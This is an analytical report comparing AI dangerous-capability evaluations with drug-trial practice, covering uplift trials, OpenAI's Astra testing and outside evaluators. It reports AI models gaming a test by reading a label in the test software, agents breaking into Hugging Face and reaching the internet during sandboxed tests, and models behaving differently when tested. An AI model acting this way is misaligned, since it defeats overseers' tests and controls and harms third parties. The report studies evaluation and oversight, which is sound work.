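The participants were also inexperienced at using AI for laboratory work. Everyone had four hours of training before randomization, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though several tasks depended on judging how something looked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A determined attacker might spend months learning to use the models well, and a trial could study that level of skill by giving people more training or selecting those who learn fastest. Its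 result would apply to skilled users, as an enriched drug trial's result applies to the kind of patients selected for it.

Recruiting participants with more experience would also make a trial more informative for its size. If 20% of them succeeded with the internet alone, about 80 people per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, a quarter of the number needed if 6.6% succeeded. The FDA recommended enrolling high-risk patients in heart-safety trials for much the same reason. But experts may need less help than novices, or make better use of it, so results from one group may not apply to the other.

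Many uplift trials are much smaller. Anthropic's 2025 trial had 8 to 10 people in each group, who spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Scoring the quality of each plan gives more information than recording only success or failure, which helps a small trial. But with nine people in each group, the average scores would have to differ by about 1.4 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of that size can detect a very large improvement but would usually miss a moderate one.

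Tests on models alone can be small too. Irregular's hacking tests included seven challenges in the hardest category, and Astra solved none of them. A model with a 35% chance of solving each challenge would still fail all seven about one time in twenty.

### What the reports disclose

In the biology and cyber sections of its system card, OpenAI discloses much of what a reader needs to judge its tests of Astra. It gives the number of questions, where they came from, how many experts took the test and what score would have caused concern. It also reports scores with and without the adjustment for refusals, and describes the tools, time and amount of human help involved in the browser and operating system tests.

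OpenAI also reports problems that would be hard for outsiders to discover. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known software flaws, but in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used another it remembered. OpenAI therefore warns that the scores may be inflated, and it built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. In one of the retired biology tests, some earlier versions of the model had used a label in the test software to work out how many answers were correct.

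OpenAI also withheld the names and exact configurations of the browser and operating system that Astra attacked, and the methods Astra used, because some systems may still be vulnerable. Several biology tests use unpublished data, which keeps the answers out of a model's training but also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. The biology section cites earlier uplift studies in real laboratories as part of the evidence but doesn't include their results.

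OpenAI introduced three of the four Critical biology tests in the same document that reported Astra's scores on them. It set their thresholds using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change them as it learns more. Astra scored well below the new thresholds (for example, 0.45 against 0.75 on the coronavirus test), so slightly lower thresholds would not have changed the conclusion. If a model scored closer to a threshold, readers would need to know that the company had fixed the threshold before seeing the score, as they do with a non-inferiority margin.

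Hong and colleagues followed CONSORT 2025, the reporting guideline for randomized trials and the companion to the SPIRIT checklist for protocols, which makes their report easier to check on this point. They published the original plan and listed their later changes, including a switch to a statistical test better suited to so few successes. An AI developer could use the same guideline for its own uplift trials without revealing dangerous information, since the sample size, comparator and success threshold would be of little help in making a weapon.

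Some outside bodies examine developers' reports. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies and found that only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial. A June progress report by METR (2026) mentions reviews of several companies' risk assessments, including Anthropic's on automated AI research. A comparison like the Future of Life Institute's can show that a company has reported no trial of a certain kind, but judging whether a trial was strong enough to detect the danger takes a closer review, with access to the elicitation settings, the individual results and the attempts that the developer did not report.

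## Where the comparison between drug trials and AI testing breaks down

An AI developer testing for dangerous capabilities often hopes to find nothing, like a drug company checking whether its drug causes heart attacks. But a dangerous capability, unlike a heart attack, can also be a selling point. A model that finds security flaws well enough to worry its developer is also useful to companies that want to fix their software.

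A developer can also lose money by missing a danger. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model is dangerous, and a clean test result saves its developer $1 billion in delays and restrictions. As in the earlier example of a harm study, a test that misses half of all dangerous models comes out clean 80% of the time, compared with 60% for a perfect test. The weak test therefore saves an extra $200 million on average, but it also leads the developer to release a dangerous model without enough protection 20% of the time. If half of those mistakes are discovered and each costs $3 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, the average loss is $300 million. That is more than the weak test saves, so the developer does better with the perfect test.

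Drug companies also face lawsuits, so the comparison holds there. The difference is that a developer able to sell the capability saves less by getting a clean result. If the saving fell to $500 million, the developer would gain only $100 million from the weak test, and a smaller risk of exposure would make the perfect test worthwhile.

### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity is evidence against a simple preference for weak tests. The company chose the tests and interpreted the results itself, and it had good excuses for a lower rating that it didn't use. It could have attributed Astra's perfect score on known software flaws to memory. Instead, it built its second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra found and used two further flaws that were previously unknown. One of the two ways to reach Critical is to break into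 "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI could have argued that its main examples, one browser and one operating system, were too few.

OpenAI had also warned the public early, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It had reached that conclusion the night before and gave transparency as its reason for announcing it.

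The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release and to limit access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Some of the delays, however, followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

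That incident also makes the rating harder to interpret, because a clean result afterwards might not have reassured anyone. Outsiders, who also test OpenAI's models, might have contradicted such a result.

A weak test also finds a danger some of the time. If a candid developer's tests catch 90% of dangerous capabilities and a strategic developer's catch 50%, the candid developer is only 1.8 times as likely to find one that is present. After such a finding, a reader who had thought the two kinds of developer equally likely would raise the probability of candour to 64%. The 29 hours that OpenAI let Astra spend attacking the browser are stronger evidence of candour than the rating, since a developer hoping the attack would fail could have stopped it after one day.

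The rating also did not prevent the release. OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient, whereas a drug company that found a serious harm before approval would have to persuade the FDA that a warning was enough. Dangerous skills are also easy to sell in cybersecurity, so the decision is a weaker guide to how developers treat doubtful results on biological weapons. OpenAI's precautionary High rating for Astra in biology is some evidence that it takes those results seriously too.

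### No approval to win and no fixed product

Unlike a drug company, an AI developer does not need a licence to sell its product, and no agency approves its test protocols. Critics in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* compare this to letting drug companies sell drugs without regulatory clearance.

Even requiring a licence to release AI models would not cover all the danger. A drug that stays in the laboratory harms nobody outside it, but an AI model can cause harm before its release. The Hugging Face attack, for example, happened during testing. Regulators would also have to set conditions for training and internal use.

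The people at risk are different too. Patients accept a drug's risks in return for its possible benefits, and a doctor who worries about one painkiller can prescribe another. But a hospital with vulnerable computers cannot protect itself by refusing to buy Astra. One successful misuse could also harm many people, so novices' average gain in an uplift trial may matter less than what the most capable user achieves.

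Models also change much faster than researchers can gather evidence about them. A good trial of an antidepressant is still useful 20 years later because the drug is the same. Hong and colleagues tested the leading models of mid-2025, but developers had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared in 2026. The problem may be getting worse. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models appear to have improved as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two years.

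An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work that showed this effect.

Finally, nobody can yet measure a developer's advantage the way Oostrom measured a drug sponsor's, because there is no large set of matching tests with different funders. Even OpenAI's and Irregular's tests of Astra used different targets. Suppose developers' own tests gave reassuring results 60% of the time and independent tests of similar models did so 45% of the time. Researchers would need about 170 tests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

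### Why developers might design better tests

Developers know how to get the best performance from their models, and they have access to the versions without safeguards. They can also test during training, and Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that this lets them correct weaknesses before release.

Outside investigators who arrive late can struggle. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack during three visits to OpenAI totalling six days. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered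 far less reliable than human researchers. More time and earlier access would have helped, so these difficulties only partly support leaving the work to developers.

The need for secrecy is a stronger argument. A full account of how Astra broke into a browser could help criminals, whereas a published trial of heart attacks does not help anyone cause one. But dangerous details and commercial secrets often overlap. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report on the company's pace of development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish gave both reasons, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

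Outside testing can also be dangerous in itself. OpenAI has disclosed that its models accessed the public internet during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Irregular, which had meant its tests to be isolated. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during one of OpenAI's own tests, so testing in-house is not clearly safer.

Expertise, access, speed and secrecy are good reasons for AI developers to run tests, but weaker reasons for them to also choose the comparator, the threshold and the minimum effort. A regulator can set the standard and leave the testing to the company, as the FDA did for diabetes drugs.

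### What each drug remedy would need

An AI equivalent of the FDA's 2008 limits would specify how much uplift a test must rule out. By the earlier calculation, ruling out a doubling of novices' success rate requires almost 90 completions of the core laboratory tasks. If participants succeeded at the 6.6% rate of Hong and colleagues' internet-only group, the trial would need about 1,300 of them. At $20,000 each, it would cost $26 million.

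Money need not be the obstacle to testing AI models in large trials. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Time is a bigger problem, because developers may replace the model before the trial ends. One solution would be to run a large trial of the strongest model each year and use quicker tests to check whether later models are much more capable.

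For models tested alone, a minimum standard could cover the number of tasks, the attempts per task and the computing time. By the rule of three, a model that fails all of 60 similar tasks probably has a success rate of no more than 5%. The standard would need frequent revision as models improve. Someone would also need the authority to treat an inconclusive test as a failed one, which OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes done voluntarily.

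Letting outsiders choose the comparator would be easier, because they would not need access to the model. They could require every uplift trial to include one group using the internet without AI and another using the best freely downloadable model. The internet-only group would help detect uplift that grows gradually from one model to the next. The other group would show how much the new model adds to the help already freely available. But developers could ignore these requirements unless the outside body had some power over them, as Germany's G-BA has over drug companies through prices.

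Pre-registration may have reduced the sponsor's advantage in drug trials. In AI testing, it would need a public registry where developers enter each test and its threshold before the test begins. OpenAI already recommends that evaluation reports specify the claim a test was designed to examine, and its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also recommends reporting the tools, elicitation methods and resources available. These disclosures help readers interpret a result, but if they appear only after the test, readers cannot tell whether the developer changed the plan or left other tests unreported.

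A developer could register a hazardous test and keep its details secret by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full plan. A government tester who later received the plan could recompute the code and confirm that the plan had not changed. Registration rules should still let testers make more attempts than they had planned. In a drug trial, trying many analyses until one succeeds produces false claims of benefit, but in a test for danger, extra attempts after a failure make the test more demanding.

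Independent funding would achieve less for AI testing than it does for drug trials unless it came with guaranteed access to the models. SINO could compare seven antipsychotics without the companies' help because the drugs were on sale. Nobody can buy an unreleased model, or a released one without its safeguards. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on developers for access and for free use of their models. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on Hugging Face and praised the access they eventually received. According to Reuters, they also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

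### Who designs the tests now

| Arrangement | Outsider's role | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can design and run its own tests | Powers in force since 2 August |
| UK AI Security Institute | Designs its own tests | Works in partnership with OpenAI |
| Illinois audit law | Checks that the developer follows its own framework | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Expected to test models and safeguards | Many details unsettled in September |
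| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Some design tests, others review or assist OpenAI's work | Short pilots agreed in November |
| White House accord | Not specified | Voluntary |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's AI Office can demand information from the makers of general-purpose models and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate a model itself. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

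Its only known actions so far are requests for information. It sent the first in August, and by late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter that Uuk describes complains that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results. The evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

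Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York law has an equivalent. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the audit checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, but a weak test could still pass if the framework allowed it. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

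The White House accord of 29 September is even less specific. Six companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but according to Reuters, the one-page document contains no rules on how to conduct the reviews.

Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's. The first of these evaluators, Accenture's AI business Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Other evaluators have argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms.

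OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access", but the pilots OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

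The four assessors have different degrees of control over what they test. METR will set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one large training run. Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's controls. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. The nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people, and can add some tests of its own, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests for further access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

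OpenAI's announcement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes these first assessments as focused on alignment (whether models behave as intended) and safeguards. OpenAI therefore still designs its own dangerous capability assessments, including the kind that led to Astra's Critical rating.
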